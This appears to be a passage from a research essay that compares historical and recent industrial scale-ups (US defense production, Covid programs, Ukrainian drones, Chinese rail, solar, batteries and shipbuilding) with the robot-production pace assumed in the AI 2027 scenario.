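The trucks, armored vehicles with hulls shaped to deflect the blast of a roadside bomb, are the most impressive case for ratings. The Pentagon gave them a DX rating so that their makers could get steel and tires first. Monthly output rose from about 80 in June 2007 to about 1,200 in December, doubling roughly every six and a half weeks. Robot output has to grow about that fast in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, if robots include humanoids, four-legged machines and arms.

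But truck production started very low and stopped growing at 1,200 a month, while the scenario requires a million robots. The truck makers had received contracts months before the rating, and they built the vehicles largely from parts that industry already made. A small program can double quickly by drawing on a large industry's steel, engines and tires, but a program as large as the industry itself cannot do so for long.

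General Motors' switch to making ventilators is the best modern example of a fast conversion. In March 2020 it began working with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, to produce a simplified version of Ventec's design at an electronics plant in Indiana. The first machines shipped about a month later, and the company finished the federal order in about five months. This supports the claim in *AI 2027* that a converted plant could start production within three months. The Act probably contributed little, because the two companies had announced their work a week before Trump ordered General Motors to accept federal contracts. The task was also modest, since the plant made about 6,000 ventilators a month and each was much simpler than a humanoid robot.

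Ratings helped infant formula manufacturers get filters and ingredients such as sugar, but the shortage had started when Abbott closed a contaminated plant in Michigan. Production there could restart only after the company had satisfied federal safety regulators, a requirement the ratings did not affect.

Mask output grew because companies added machines. 3M made about 22 million N95 masks a month in the United States before the pandemic and more than four times as many by the end of 2020. It began raising output that January, before the government placed any order under the Act, so public money added to an expansion already under way.

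New mines and smelters took much longer. Aluminum output doubled over about four years after 1950, even with federal loans and guaranteed purchases. In 2022 President Biden invoked Title III for battery minerals, and the following year the Pentagon awarded Albemarle $90 million for a lithium mine in North Carolina that has not yet opened. The Pentagon's investment in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, also depends on a magnet plant that the company expects to start up about three years after the deal.

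### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the government's Covid vaccine program, combined funding with priority ratings. It paid companies to develop vaccines and promised to buy doses, in some cases before trials had shown that the vaccines worked. Factories could therefore prepare for mass production during the trials. The government risked losing money on vaccines that failed in order to avoid months of delay.

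The government launched the program in May 2020, and the first authorized doses shipped in December. Moderna and Pfizer's partner BioNTech had already worked on their method for years, which helps explain how quickly they had a product to make. Even so, output was slow at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December but reached about three million. Deliveries reached roughly 300 million doses only at the end of April 2021, almost a year after the launch.

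Priority ratings helped vaccine makers get scarce supplies and factory time. But Catalent, a contract manufacturer, had to put vaccine work ahead of Tepezza, a drug for a serious eye disease, and patients went without it for several months. If robot makers received top ratings for motors and chips, hospitals and power companies that needed the same parts would also have to wait.

Reserving a factory did not guarantee usable output either. The government paid Emergent BioSolutions to hold capacity at its Baltimore plant, where workers contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in early 2021. AI supervision of the kind *AI 2027* describes might have caught that mistake, but it would have done less to shorten trials or the construction of production lines.

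Ward notes that pandemic uses of the Act led to little litigation because most of the companies took part willingly. They had a guaranteed buyer, and refusing would have damaged their reputations. Robot makers in the scenario would also have a rich customer, so most of the mobilization might proceed without compulsion. Companies losing datacenters or supplies to a competitor would have the strongest reasons to sue.

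### The energy program of 2026

The Trump administration's energy program shows how long Title III money can take to produce anything in peacetime. Congress provided $1 billion in July 2025. On 20 April 2026, Trump issued five determinations under Section 303, covering grid equipment, coal, natural gas, petroleum and large-scale energy infrastructure. He used the waiver in all five, so projects above $50 million did not need separate approval from Congress.

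The first large awards came by June. They set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In October the Energy Department added up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

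On 22 October the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for refineries. Its *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) predicts that this will raise output by millions of gallons a day but gives no date. The department had not finished choosing the recipients. American refineries process around 700 million gallons of crude oil a day, so an extra five million would add less than 1%. On the same day, Trump signed a memorandum that gave the defense secretary similar powers over petroleum but named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

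These announcements total as much as $742 million. Roll Call gives a construction time for only one of the projects, the power lines, which should take two years and add about 290 megawatts of capacity. The government announced that project 15 months after the appropriation, so the whole process will take more than three years. A government in more of a hurry, or one with AI preparing the paperwork, could probably cut the first 15 months a great deal, but the two years of construction would be harder to shorten.

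Politics also affected where the money went. Several of the October announcements helped Republicans in close races. The pipeline's route runs into New York, where state officials have opposed it, and the Act does not waive environmental or local permits, so federal money alone cannot get it built.

### Renewal and the Modernization Act

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap budget law extended them to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the law in early September. It also bars the Pentagon from using the money it provides to start new production or raise production rates above 2026 levels, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

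In early December the Act was again within days of expiring. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, so another renewal is likely, but it has let the Act lapse twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole Gulf War, and the second came in October and November 2025. Priority ratings and Title III funding expire with the Act, but a few provisions, including the one on agreements between companies, are permanent.

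The DPA Modernization Act would extend the law to September 2031 and change how it works. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching one. In June, House members also proposed similar text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, 2026).

The bill would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies often, so this might be a small obstacle. The bill would also stop the government from controlling the civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, with one possible 180-day extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That is long enough for the events in *AI 2027*, but not for a mobilization as long as America's in the Second World War.

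Title III would become easier to use in some ways. The bill would drop the requirement for an act of Congress above $50 million and raise the fund's annual carryover limit from $750 million to $2 billion. In exchange, Congress would end the President's power to waive the remaining conditions, and officials from several agencies would make decisions that now belong to the President. The government could buy shares in a company only if its stake stayed below 15%.

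The bill would also let the President "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies and minerals, and permitting for the infrastructure needed to produce them. It does not define "relevant" or list the permits he could waive. A president might try to use the waiver for robot factories, but opponents could challenge that use under the major questions doctrine because the wording is vague.

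## Weapons output since 2022: shells, missiles and drones

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the American war with Iran in 2026 used up ammunition much faster than factories could replace it. These wars are the nearest modern test of industrial mobilization, because governments urgently wanted more weapons and had to get them from today's factories and supply chains. But neither the United States nor China has mobilized fully for either war, and no AI has directed a national production drive. Output growth varied greatly by product. American shell output rose about two and a half times in four years, while Ukrainian drone production grew from volunteer workshops to millions of drones a year.

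### American shells

The standard American artillery shell is a steel cylinder 155 mm across, filled with explosive. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States was making about 14,000 a month. According to a ProPublica investigation, General Dynamics was the country's only maker of the steel bodies, which it produced mainly at a century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania.

The Army's early goals were modest. Defense Daily's *Army Taps GD OTS, American Ordnance For $993.8 Million Deal* describes a contract to add 12,000 to 20,000 shells a month, for a total of at most 34,000. The Pentagon later aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. In March 2026, five months after that deadline, output was 36,000 a month, according to Pentagon inspector general findings quoted in Altman (2026), *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. Vandiver (2026) reports that the Army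 had spent $4.5 billion on shell production by September 2025.

At that pace, output doubles about every three years, compared with about six months for American munitions in 1942.

One set of plants makes the steel bodies of 155mm shells, and another fills them with explosive and packs them. Army Times (2026) reported that the inspector general called the bodies "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000 shells a month. The figures for each plant come from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

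| Plant making shell bodies | Planned per month | Made per month, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

Scranton fell behind because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. The plants together made about 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the Army received in finished shells, so filling and packing probably limited output too. The Army is modernizing a filling plant in Iowa and adding two more, in Kansas and Arkansas. It expects them to handle 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but output will still depend on the supply of bodies.

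In July 2026 the Army expected the other three body plants to reach 71,000 a month by September. It planned to get another 20,000 a month from Mesquite and 9,000 from new suppliers by December 2028. Even if all of this happens, the Army will reach its goal more than three years late. The inspector general complained that the Army hadn't explained how a plant with no usable output would start producing at the planned rate.

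Firing more shells also wears out more guns. In October the US Army was looking for more makers of howitzer barrels, amid concern that the government's only barrel plant couldn't keep up, according to Peck (2026) in *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*.

### The failure at Mesquite

The Mesquite plant, near Dallas, is a useful case because the government waived ordinary rules to get it built quickly. The Army issued the first contract in November 2022 without considering competing proposals. The next month Congress dropped competitive bidding requirements for Ukraine-related work and made it easier for companies to start before agreeing on final terms.

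General Dynamics proposed using machines from Repkon, a Turkish company that already had a production line available. Repkon had designed the line for the M107, an older shell made from different steel, and had never used it to make the M795 that the Army wanted. Repkon also refused to let the Americans inspect lines working in other countries. Army officials accepted the risk because they expected adapting these machines to be faster than buying new ones, and they ordered three lines instead of the one General Dynamics had proposed.

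The plant opened in May 2024, 18 months after the first contract. Former workers told ProPublica that its presses misshaped nearly every shell and that robot arms caught fire. The machine that stretched the steel often cracked it. General Dynamics had missed eight deadlines by August 2025, when the Army stopped work on two of the lines. The Army now puts the cost at $533 million.

ProPublica suggests that the usual contracting safeguards might have exposed the problem before the Army committed itself. The Army replies that it couldn't formally test the line until all the machinery was in place. It could still have ordered one line and waited to see whether it worked. The waivers sped up the contract and probably the opening, but they didn't increase output. One bad plant doesn't prove that waivers usually backfire, and a former Army official said that other investments in shell production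 had gone better.

The Mesquite plant is also relevant to the fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027*. A very capable AI might have saved years by working out that the machines were unsuitable before anyone bought them, but it could have done much less once they were on the factory floor. General Dynamics is now replacing most of them with traditional equipment and has hired Deterrence, a three-year-old company, to add AI to the plant. General Dynamics expects to be in production in 2027. The M795 is only slightly longer and heavier than the M107, whereas a car plant that switched to making robots would be changing its product entirely.

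### European shells

European governments also missed their deadline. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year. The following January its foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, admitted that only about half would arrive on time, and deliveries did not approach a million until about the end of 2024. The European Commission put the continent's capacity at a million shells a year in January 2024 and expected it to reach two million by the end of 2025. Capacity would then have doubled in about two years, although factories may produce less than their capacity.

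New plants in Europe took about as long to build as American ones. The German arms maker Rheinmetall broke ground on a shell plant at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it 18 months later, in August 2025. It planned to reach full output of 350,000 shells a year only in 2027. Ford's wartime bomber plant at Willow Run had a similar schedule.

### American interceptors after the war with Iran

An interceptor is a missile that shoots down other missiles or aircraft. By August 2026, American forces had fired about 1,700 Patriot interceptors and 200 of the longer-range THAAD type at Iranian weapons, according to a press report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the military had probably used half to two-thirds of its stock of certain interceptors.

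CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates how long replacement will take. The table adds Tomahawk, a cruise missile for attacking targets on land, and takes some of the production goals from CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*

| Missile | Recent output per year | Planned capacity per year | Stock back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (PAC-3 MSE) | about 650 | 2,000 by 2030 | Mid-2029 or later |
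| THAAD | 96 | 400 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | under 200 | more than 1,000 | Late 2030 |

CSIS made these estimates after the first 39 days of fighting. The war has since resumed, so the real dates are probably later.

CSIS breaks the delay into stages, using the JASSM cruise missile as an example. After Congress provides the money, the Pentagon takes about six months to sign a contract. The first missile arrives 36 months later, and the rest of the year's order takes another 11 months, so the whole process takes almost four and a half years. AI could presumably cut the six months of negotiation to days. Part of the 36 months may be time spent waiting behind other customers' orders. A government could shorten that wait with a priority rating, which would delay the other customers. The rest is the time it takes to make and assemble the parts.

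Old purchasing decisions also explain much of the low output. The United States bought an average of 225 Patriot missiles a year over the past decade. Lockheed Martin could produce about 2,000 a year with its existing tools and buildings if it ran extra shifts, but it would need more workers and more parts from its suppliers. The tripling planned for 2030 therefore depends heavily on suppliers and workers. At five times the planned speed, the tripling would take less than a year.

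The CSIS analysts concluded that "the problem today isn't money; it's time." A later CSIS report gives some reason to doubt that money isn't a problem. The Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriot missiles in July 2026, but 92% of the Patriots in its 2027 budget request depend on a separate spending bill that Congress might not pass. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking production and funding to what the military needs (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). Ordinary budget politics has continued despite wide agreement that the shortage is urgent.

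### Why Ukraine's drones scaled faster

Early in the war, volunteers and small workshops assembled many of Ukraine's drones. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of one million drones for 2024. *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* reports that Ukraine has since announced it can make three million a year, and puts American output at 20,000 to 30,000.

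Most of these drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. Their motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards are commercial products that Chinese factories were already making in enormous numbers for hobbyists and electronics companies. A workshop could buy the parts and start assembling drones within weeks, whereas a shell maker needs purpose-built forges and presses.

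Production is also spread over hundreds of companies, so one bad design or failed factory has little effect on total output. By contrast, the Pentagon had counted on a single plant at Mesquite for nearly a third of its shell bodies.

Drones need less testing before use than shells do. Soldiers can try a new model at the front and tell the maker what went wrong, and a dud costs a few hundred dollars. A faulty shell can explode inside the gun and kill the crew, so the Army requires proof that a new production line meets its specifications before accepting shells from it.

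Explosives and rocket motors are harder to scale. A small attack drone carries a kilogram or two of explosive, often taken from an existing munition, while an M795 shell holds about 11 kilograms. The Army is paying $435 million for a new factory to make TNT, the main filling. Small quadcopters run on batteries, but missiles also need solid rocket motors, and two companies dominate American production of those.

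The number of drones overstates how much industry Ukraine has built. At about $500 each, three million drones would cost $1.5 billion, enough to buy about 385 Patriot missiles at the $3.9 million price given by Small Wars Journal, or roughly seven months of current Patriot production. Ukrainian officials have said that their factories could make more drones than the government can afford to buy, so funding limits output.

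Like the American makers of mine-resistant trucks, Ukraine could grow this fast because it drew on a parts industry much larger than its own needs. Robots use many of the same kinds of parts as drones, which supports the case for the rapid start in *AI 2027*. But many of those parts come from China. American robot makers would need other suppliers if Beijing cut them off, so the United States and China might not scale up at similar speeds.

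The Pentagon is trying to copy Ukraine's approach. It launched a $1.1 billion program in December 2025 to get about 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027. The Army is also making drone factories out of depots and arsenals that once produced tank parts and shells, according to *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part* (Judson, 2025).

Some missile makers are taking a similar route with simpler designs. Anduril, a young defense company, agreed in May 2026 to supply a low-cost cruise missile and expects to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. A Tomahawk takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. If Anduril meets its schedule, that would suggest much of the usual delay comes from how older missiles were designed and bought. AI engineers could plausibly help by designing weapons and robots around parts that are already plentiful.

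### Russia's war economy

Russia moved arms factories to round-the-clock shifts and raised output far above the prewar level. NATO intelligence estimates from early 2024 put its production at about 250,000 artillery rounds a month, or three million a year. These estimates are uncertain and may include refurbished ammunition. Russia also imported large quantities of shells from North Korea. Its tank deliveries overstate new production because they include old tanks taken from storage and repaired.

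Russia builds its version of Iran's Shahed attack drone in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, where assembly began in 2023. Alabuga is a real example of a zone producing weapons within months, but it started with a finished design and kits from Iran.

Russia did this while keeping most of its economy civilian. Its official military spending in 2025 was 7.5% of GDP, about the share Britain spent in 1938, the year before it entered the Second World War. The official figure misses some military spending, but most of the economy is still civilian after allowing for that.

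### Which countries are on a wartime footing?

CSIS classes Russia, Ukraine and Israel as wartime economies, meaning they have mobilized production for a long conflict and spend well above their usual level on defense. Israel spent 7.8% of GDP in 2025. Ukraine's 39.6% is close to the American peak in the Second World War, although foreign aid makes its effort hard to compare with one a country finances alone. Poland is not at war but has doubled its military spending in ten years, and CSIS cites it as a country building toward a wartime footing.

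The President's 2027 budget request would raise the American share from 3.1% to about 4.6%. CSIS finds "meaningful progress" in American industry. About 10,000 firms entered the defense market in two years, and the Pentagon has signed long-term agreements that give missile makers a reason to expand. But by CSIS's measures, lead times and stockpiles still need to improve a great deal. As of mid-2026, the cheaper versions of the main American missiles were not yet in production.

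The United States has committed too little of its economy to test how fast it could raise weapons output. A government spending 40% of GDP could pay for several competing shell plants at once and accept that some would fail. It would also need far more workers and materials. At a 2025 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Senator Jack Reed called shortages of both the biggest obstacles to raising production. AI instruction might help new workers learn faster, but the supply of materials depends more on mines and processing plants. American output of rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tons in 2022 to 8,900 in 2025, but China still makes over 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which missiles, drones and robots use.

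## China's state-directed buildouts: rail, solar, batteries and ships

China's industrial lead extends well beyond rare-earth magnets. High-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and ships all grew from a small base after 2000 with heavy state support. Their growth shows how fast China can build in peacetime, without very capable AI. A Chinese company can build a factory in under a year, but these industries took about six to eight years to lead the world and well over a decade to reach their present size.

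### From decision to world lead

| Industry | Early decision | First large output | World lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail | National plan, 2004 | Beijing–Tianjin line, August 2008 | Longest network by about 2010 |
| Solar panels | City of Wuxi backs the panel maker Suntech, 2001 | About 1 gigawatt (GW) of cells, 2007 | Largest producer by about 2008 |
| Electric-car batteries | National trials of electric vehicles, 2009 | About 16 gigawatt-hours (GWh), 2015 | CATL the largest maker, 2017 |
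| Ships | Premier's goal, 2002 | 19 million tons, 2007 | Largest producer, 2009 |

The starting dates of these buildouts are debatable. China's railway ministry first proposed a high-speed line between Beijing and Shanghai in 1990. Construction began in 2008, and the ministry opened all 1,318 km a little over three years later. *China's High-Speed Rail Development*, a World Bank study (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu 2019), reports that construction of a line usually starts less than a year after its feasibility study begins. Most of the delay on the Beijing–Shanghai line came before the government had committed to building it.

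China's central government began supporting solar only after almost a decade of private and local effort, according to IGCC, a University of California research institute. The first national subsidy for solar power sold to the grid came in 2009, when China was already the largest panel maker and exported most of its panels.

In shipbuilding, the central government set the goal first. In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji said that China hoped to become the largest shipbuilding country by 2015, and it did so in 2009. An official plan in 2006 called for 15 million deadweight tons (a measure of how much ships can carry) a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015, and the yards passed both targets by 2008. Railway builders also beat the target in their 2004 plan, which was 12,000 km of high-speed line by 2020. China had more than that by the end of 2014.

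The rail lengths up to 2023 come from chinadata.live's *China High-Speed Railway Mileage*, an unofficial compilation. The other figures are from the Chinese government and industry associations.

| Year | High-speed rail, thousand km | Solar panels, GW | Batteries, GWh | Ships, million deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.1 | 11 | – | 65.6 |
| 2011 | 6.6 | 21 | – | 76.7 |
| 2012 | 9.4 | 23 | – | 60.2 |
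| 2013 | 11.0 | 27 | – | 45.3 |
| 2014 | 16.5 | 36 | – | 39.1 |
| 2015 | 19.8 | 46 | – | 41.8 |
| 2016 | 23.0 | 58 | – | 35.3 |
| 2017 | 25.2 | 75 | 45 | 42.7 |
| 2018 | 29.0 | 84 | 71 | 34.6 |
| 2019 | 35.4 | 99 | 85 | 36.7 |
| 2020 | 37.9 | 125 | 83 | 38.5 |
| 2021 | 40.2 | 182 | 220 | 39.7 |
| 2022 | 42.3 | 289 | 546 | 37.9 |
| 2023 | 45.0 | 499 | 778 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 47 | 588 | 1,097 | 48.2 |
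| 2025 | over 50 | – | about 1,700 | 53.7 |

The battery figures cover vehicles only until 2022 and include grid storage after that.

The fastest growth in the table is in batteries, where output rose 6.5-fold between 2020 and 2022. It doubled every nine months, close to the eight months for American fighter planes in the Second World War, but battery makers had already been building up for a decade. Solar output grew 76% a year between 2004 and 2013, doubling about every 15 months, according to *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025).

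Growth didn't always last. Ship output more than halved between 2011 and 2016, and in 2025 it was still 30% below its peak. China added more than 6,000 km of high-speed line in 2019 but has averaged a little over 2,000 km a year since 2020. It plans to have about 60,000 km by 2030, according to Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology, expand network in 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

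### Targets, land, credit and losses

Beijing usually starts by naming an industry as strategic in a five-year plan, sometimes with a production target, and provinces and cities then compete to attract it. Twelve provinces singled out shipbuilding in their plans for 2006 to 2010, and sixteen did so in the next round. Local officials have a personal incentive to take part, since their promotion depends partly on local economic growth. In a study of 770,000 Chinese industrial policy documents cited by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, 84% came from governments below the national level.

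Local governments control land and have influence over lenders, so they can make a new factory cheap to start. Coastal governments sold land to shipyards at low prices and simplified their licensing, and Jiangsu province set up special banks to lend to shipyards. Provinces also own shares in the companies that build high-speed rail lines, and often pay for these shares with land. The shares typically fund half the cost of a line, and borrowing funds the rest.

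Once enough factories open in one area, suppliers follow. A company can then get a new part made nearby, try it and ask for changes within days. Denain and Rivière think this is why Chinese makers of robot gearboxes can improve their designs much faster than their Japanese competitors, whose suppliers and customers are farther apart.

Rail contractors also gained from repetition by using standard designs and moving their crews and bridge-beam plants from one line to the next. The government rarely changed a plan after approving it, so suppliers could invest in equipment knowing that more orders would come. Lawrence and colleagues estimate an average cost of $17 million to $21 million per kilometer, roughly a third less than elsewhere.

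Local governments and state banks also put up with heavy losses. More than 30 new shipyards opened each year during the boom. Hundreds of Chinese companies tried to make polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, between 2006 and 2012. Most went bankrupt, the solar analyst Jenny Chase told Shi. Many of the less busy rail lines earn barely enough to cover trains and maintenance, and will pay nothing toward their debts for years.

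This is wasteful, but it protects the national program from any single bad decision. The failure of one plant, at Mesquite, set back the US Army's whole shell program. Chinese solar output kept growing while most of the companies that tried to make polysilicon failed.

Rapid construction also compromised safety. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The government cut train speeds and suspended approval of new lines.

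### What the subsidies bought

Nobody has a full record of China's shipbuilding subsidies, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated them from the behavior of shipyards. They inferred the costs of opening a yard, expanding it and building ships in China, and how far those costs fell after the policies began. They treated the unexplained drop as subsidy.

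They estimate that China's support for shipbuilding totaled 624 billion yuan, or $91 billion, from 2006 to 2013. About 69% of it helped new yards to open. They estimate that the support raised investment by 140%, the number of new yards by 120%, and China's share of the world market by more than 40%. About 70% of the extra output replaced ships that Japan or South Korea would otherwise have built.

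The program was a poor business investment, since the shipbuilders' extra lifetime profits were worth only 18% of the subsidies. A government preparing for a war might not care about profit, so output is a better test. Subsidies for production and for expanding yards raised the industry's revenue by about one and a half times their cost. Subsidies for opening new yards were wasteful even by that measure, because they attracted small, inefficient firms that were often idle after the 2008 financial crisis. The government stopped approving new yards in 2009 and later gave preference to a list of firms, though Barwick and colleagues find that the list favored state-owned companies over more efficient ones.

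Solar subsidies seem to have worked better. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues compared cities that introduced them with similar cities that never did. In the subsidized cities, patenting rose by 64%, and output and exports rose sharply. The economists estimate that each dollar of subsidy produced $1.65 of benefit for Chinese citizens, not counting cleaner air and lower carbon emissions. That figure includes cheaper energy for consumers, so it can't be compared directly with the 18% for ships, which covers only the builders' profits.

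Solar companies learned from making panels, and what they learned spread to other companies and cities, but Barwick and colleagues found no sign of such industry-wide learning in shipbuilding. A shorter 2026 version of *Ray of Hope?* suggests that a young, high-tech industry has more to learn. Robot making is also young, so solar is probably a better guide than shipbuilding to how it would respond to subsidies.

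Even in solar, local policy accounted for only 40–50% of the national growth in innovation and revenue and of the fall in prices. The rest had other causes, including growing demand for energy in China and abroad. A government can order factories to expand, but these industries also had willing customers.

### Tesla in Shanghai and the mask surge

Tesla's Shanghai car plant is the best-known example of fast construction in China. Tesla signed an agreement with the city in July 2018 and broke ground in January 2019. Denain and Rivière report that the plant was making trial cars eight months later. The first deliveries came at the end of December, about 17 months after the agreement.

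Shanghai gave Tesla a site and quick approvals, and Chinese banks lent much of the money. In return, Tesla agreed to invest 14 billion yuan within five years and to pay at least 2.2 billion yuan a year in tax from the end of 2023, or give the land back. The company already knew how to build the Model 3, which it had made in California since 2017. It imported most of the parts at first, so the plant could open before local suppliers were ready.

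Denain and Rivière find that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months in China, and as little as six to nine, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla took about 17 months to start production in Texas and about two years near Berlin. The gap supports the idea that China could build greenfield robot plants sooner than the United States. But even Tesla's Shanghai plant took more than twice the three months that *AI 2027* allows for its zones to start producing, and it didn't make close to half a million cars in a year until 2021.

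Mask makers expanded output far faster. When Covid broke out in January 2020, China could make about 20 million masks a day. On 29 February it made 116 million, twelve times as many as on 1 February, according to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. Output was unusually low in early February because many workers were on holiday for Lunar New Year. Compared with normal capacity, the rise was about sixfold, or a doubling about every 12 days. Even the robot target in *AI 2027*, broadly counted, needs a doubling only about every seven weeks.

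Much of the increase came from companies that had never made masks. The car and battery maker BYD built its own mask machines and was making five million masks a day by mid-March, about a month after it started. Production was then limited by the supply of melt-blown fabric, the filter layer inside a mask, whose price rose more than tenfold. The state oil company Sinopec built its first production lines for the fabric in about two weeks. Some of the output was poor, and the Dutch government recalled 600,000 Chinese masks that March because they didn't meet its standard.

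The mask surge is good evidence that Chinese companies can switch products within weeks when the state and the public support the switch and the market rewards it. It is weaker evidence about robots. A mask is a few layers of fabric with ear loops, and a mask-making machine fits in a small room. A humanoid robot has dozens of motors and precision gears, which nobody can make by adjusting a sewing or packaging line.

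### Chips and airliners

Advanced chips have taken much longer. In 2014 the government published a national plan for the industry and set up a chip investment fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan. The following year, its *Made in China 2025* program led to a widely quoted goal that by 2025 China would make 70% of the chips it used. Industry analysts put the share at about 17% in 2021, including chips from foreign-owned plants in China. One company in Wuhan planned to spend 128 billion yuan but closed in 2021 without making a chip.

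The effort led to rapid growth in Chinese output of older kinds of chip, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor made in China. But Taiwan's TSMC had begun mass production with comparable technology in 2018. Under American pressure, the Netherlands doesn't let China buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine but hadn't yet made working chips with it.

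China's airliner program has been slower still. The government approved a large passenger jet in 2007 and created a state company, Comac, the next year to build it. The plane, the C919, first flew in 2017 and reached its first airline in December 2022, almost 16 years after the approval. Comac originally aimed to deliver 75 in 2025 but delivered about 15. It buys the engines from a French-American company, and the United States suspended their export for several weeks in 2025.

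The industries that grew quickly started with machinery they could buy. Early Chinese solar companies bought production lines from Europe, the United States and Japan, and Tesla brought a finished design. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the lithography machines they most need, and designing one means rediscovering many things ASML and its suppliers learned over decades.

Failure in aviation also has worse consequences than the money lost on a bad solar panel. A bad airliner can kill everyone on board, so regulators require years of test flights. Comac also makes so few planes that its workers have little chance to learn by repetition, while a panel maker produces millions of nearly identical units.

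Very capable AI would probably help most in these slow industries, because missing knowledge caused more of the delay there. It might design a chipmaking machine in weeks, but someone would still have to make the mirrors and lasers, and AI couldn't replace all of the flight tests. Robots fall between the fast and slow industries. Their bodies use many of the same parts and processes as cars and drones, but the most capable ones would also need advanced chips.

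### Robots, debt and overcapacity

In November 2023 the industry ministry published a plan for humanoid robots that called for mass production by 2025 and an internationally competitive supply chain by 2027. Local governments responded much as they had in solar. By November 2025 China had more than 150 humanoid companies, and the NDRC was warning that too many were making similar machines. Companies worldwide made only about 16,000 humanoids that year.

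China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritizes both robots and chips. Shortly before the plan was adopted, Arcesati wrote in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that she expected it to direct "massive support" to the chip industry, on top of reported new subsidies of up to 500 billion yuan. She added that many of the local governments rushing to promote AI were short of cash.

A shortage of money could weaken competition among cities. Cities used to raise much of their money by selling land, but the property slump cut this income from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. Many had also borrowed heavily through companies they own, which kept the debt off their official accounts. In its *U.S.-China Economic and Trade Relations (Year in Review)*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a "two-speed economy" in which growth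 is weak overall but advanced manufacturing still gets plenty of credit and policy support. In an emergency, the central government could also borrow, since its own debt is fairly low. Local debt would therefore slow a peacetime race among cities more than a national mobilization that Beijing paid for.

Since 2025 the government has tried to limit the price wars that local competition encourages. Its "anti-involution" campaign targets companies that sell below cost to gain market share. Xi Jinping has criticized local governments for all backing the same few industries, and regulators have pressed solar companies to close outdated plants. By late 2025 the campaign had done little to reduce capacity. Almost a quarter of Chinese firms were losing money, and investment in manufacturing was still growing.

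### Would spare capacity help?

Idle factories helped the United States mobilize quickly after 1940, and China now has many of them. Its car industry is the most relevant to making robots. China made about 31 million vehicles in 2024, when the industry ran at about 72% of capacity, according to official figures. At full capacity, it could make roughly 12 million more a year, or a million a month.

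If factories could make one robot in place of each car, China's idle car capacity alone could produce the million robots a month in *AI 2027* without reducing car production. American companies would have to stop making cars in the plants they converted. The scenario still has the two countries moving at about the same speed.

This calculation is only a rough upper limit. Much of the idle capacity is in petrol-car lines, whose presses and engine equipment would be of little use for making robots. The buildings, power supply and trained workers would help, but the company would still need new tooling and a supply of motors and gears. Conversion may not save much time in China, where new factories go up quickly. Its main advantage would be that loss-making car companies would welcome the orders.

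Solar factories have even more spare capacity, but their machines can make little besides solar panels. A shortage of one input can also hold back the whole supply chain. In 2021 China had 79% of the world's polysilicon capacity and 97% of its capacity for wafers, the thin slices that become solar cells, according to Canary Media. Polysilicon still ran short, and its price quadrupled in about a year while other parts of the chain were oversupplied, according to the International Energy Agency's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*.

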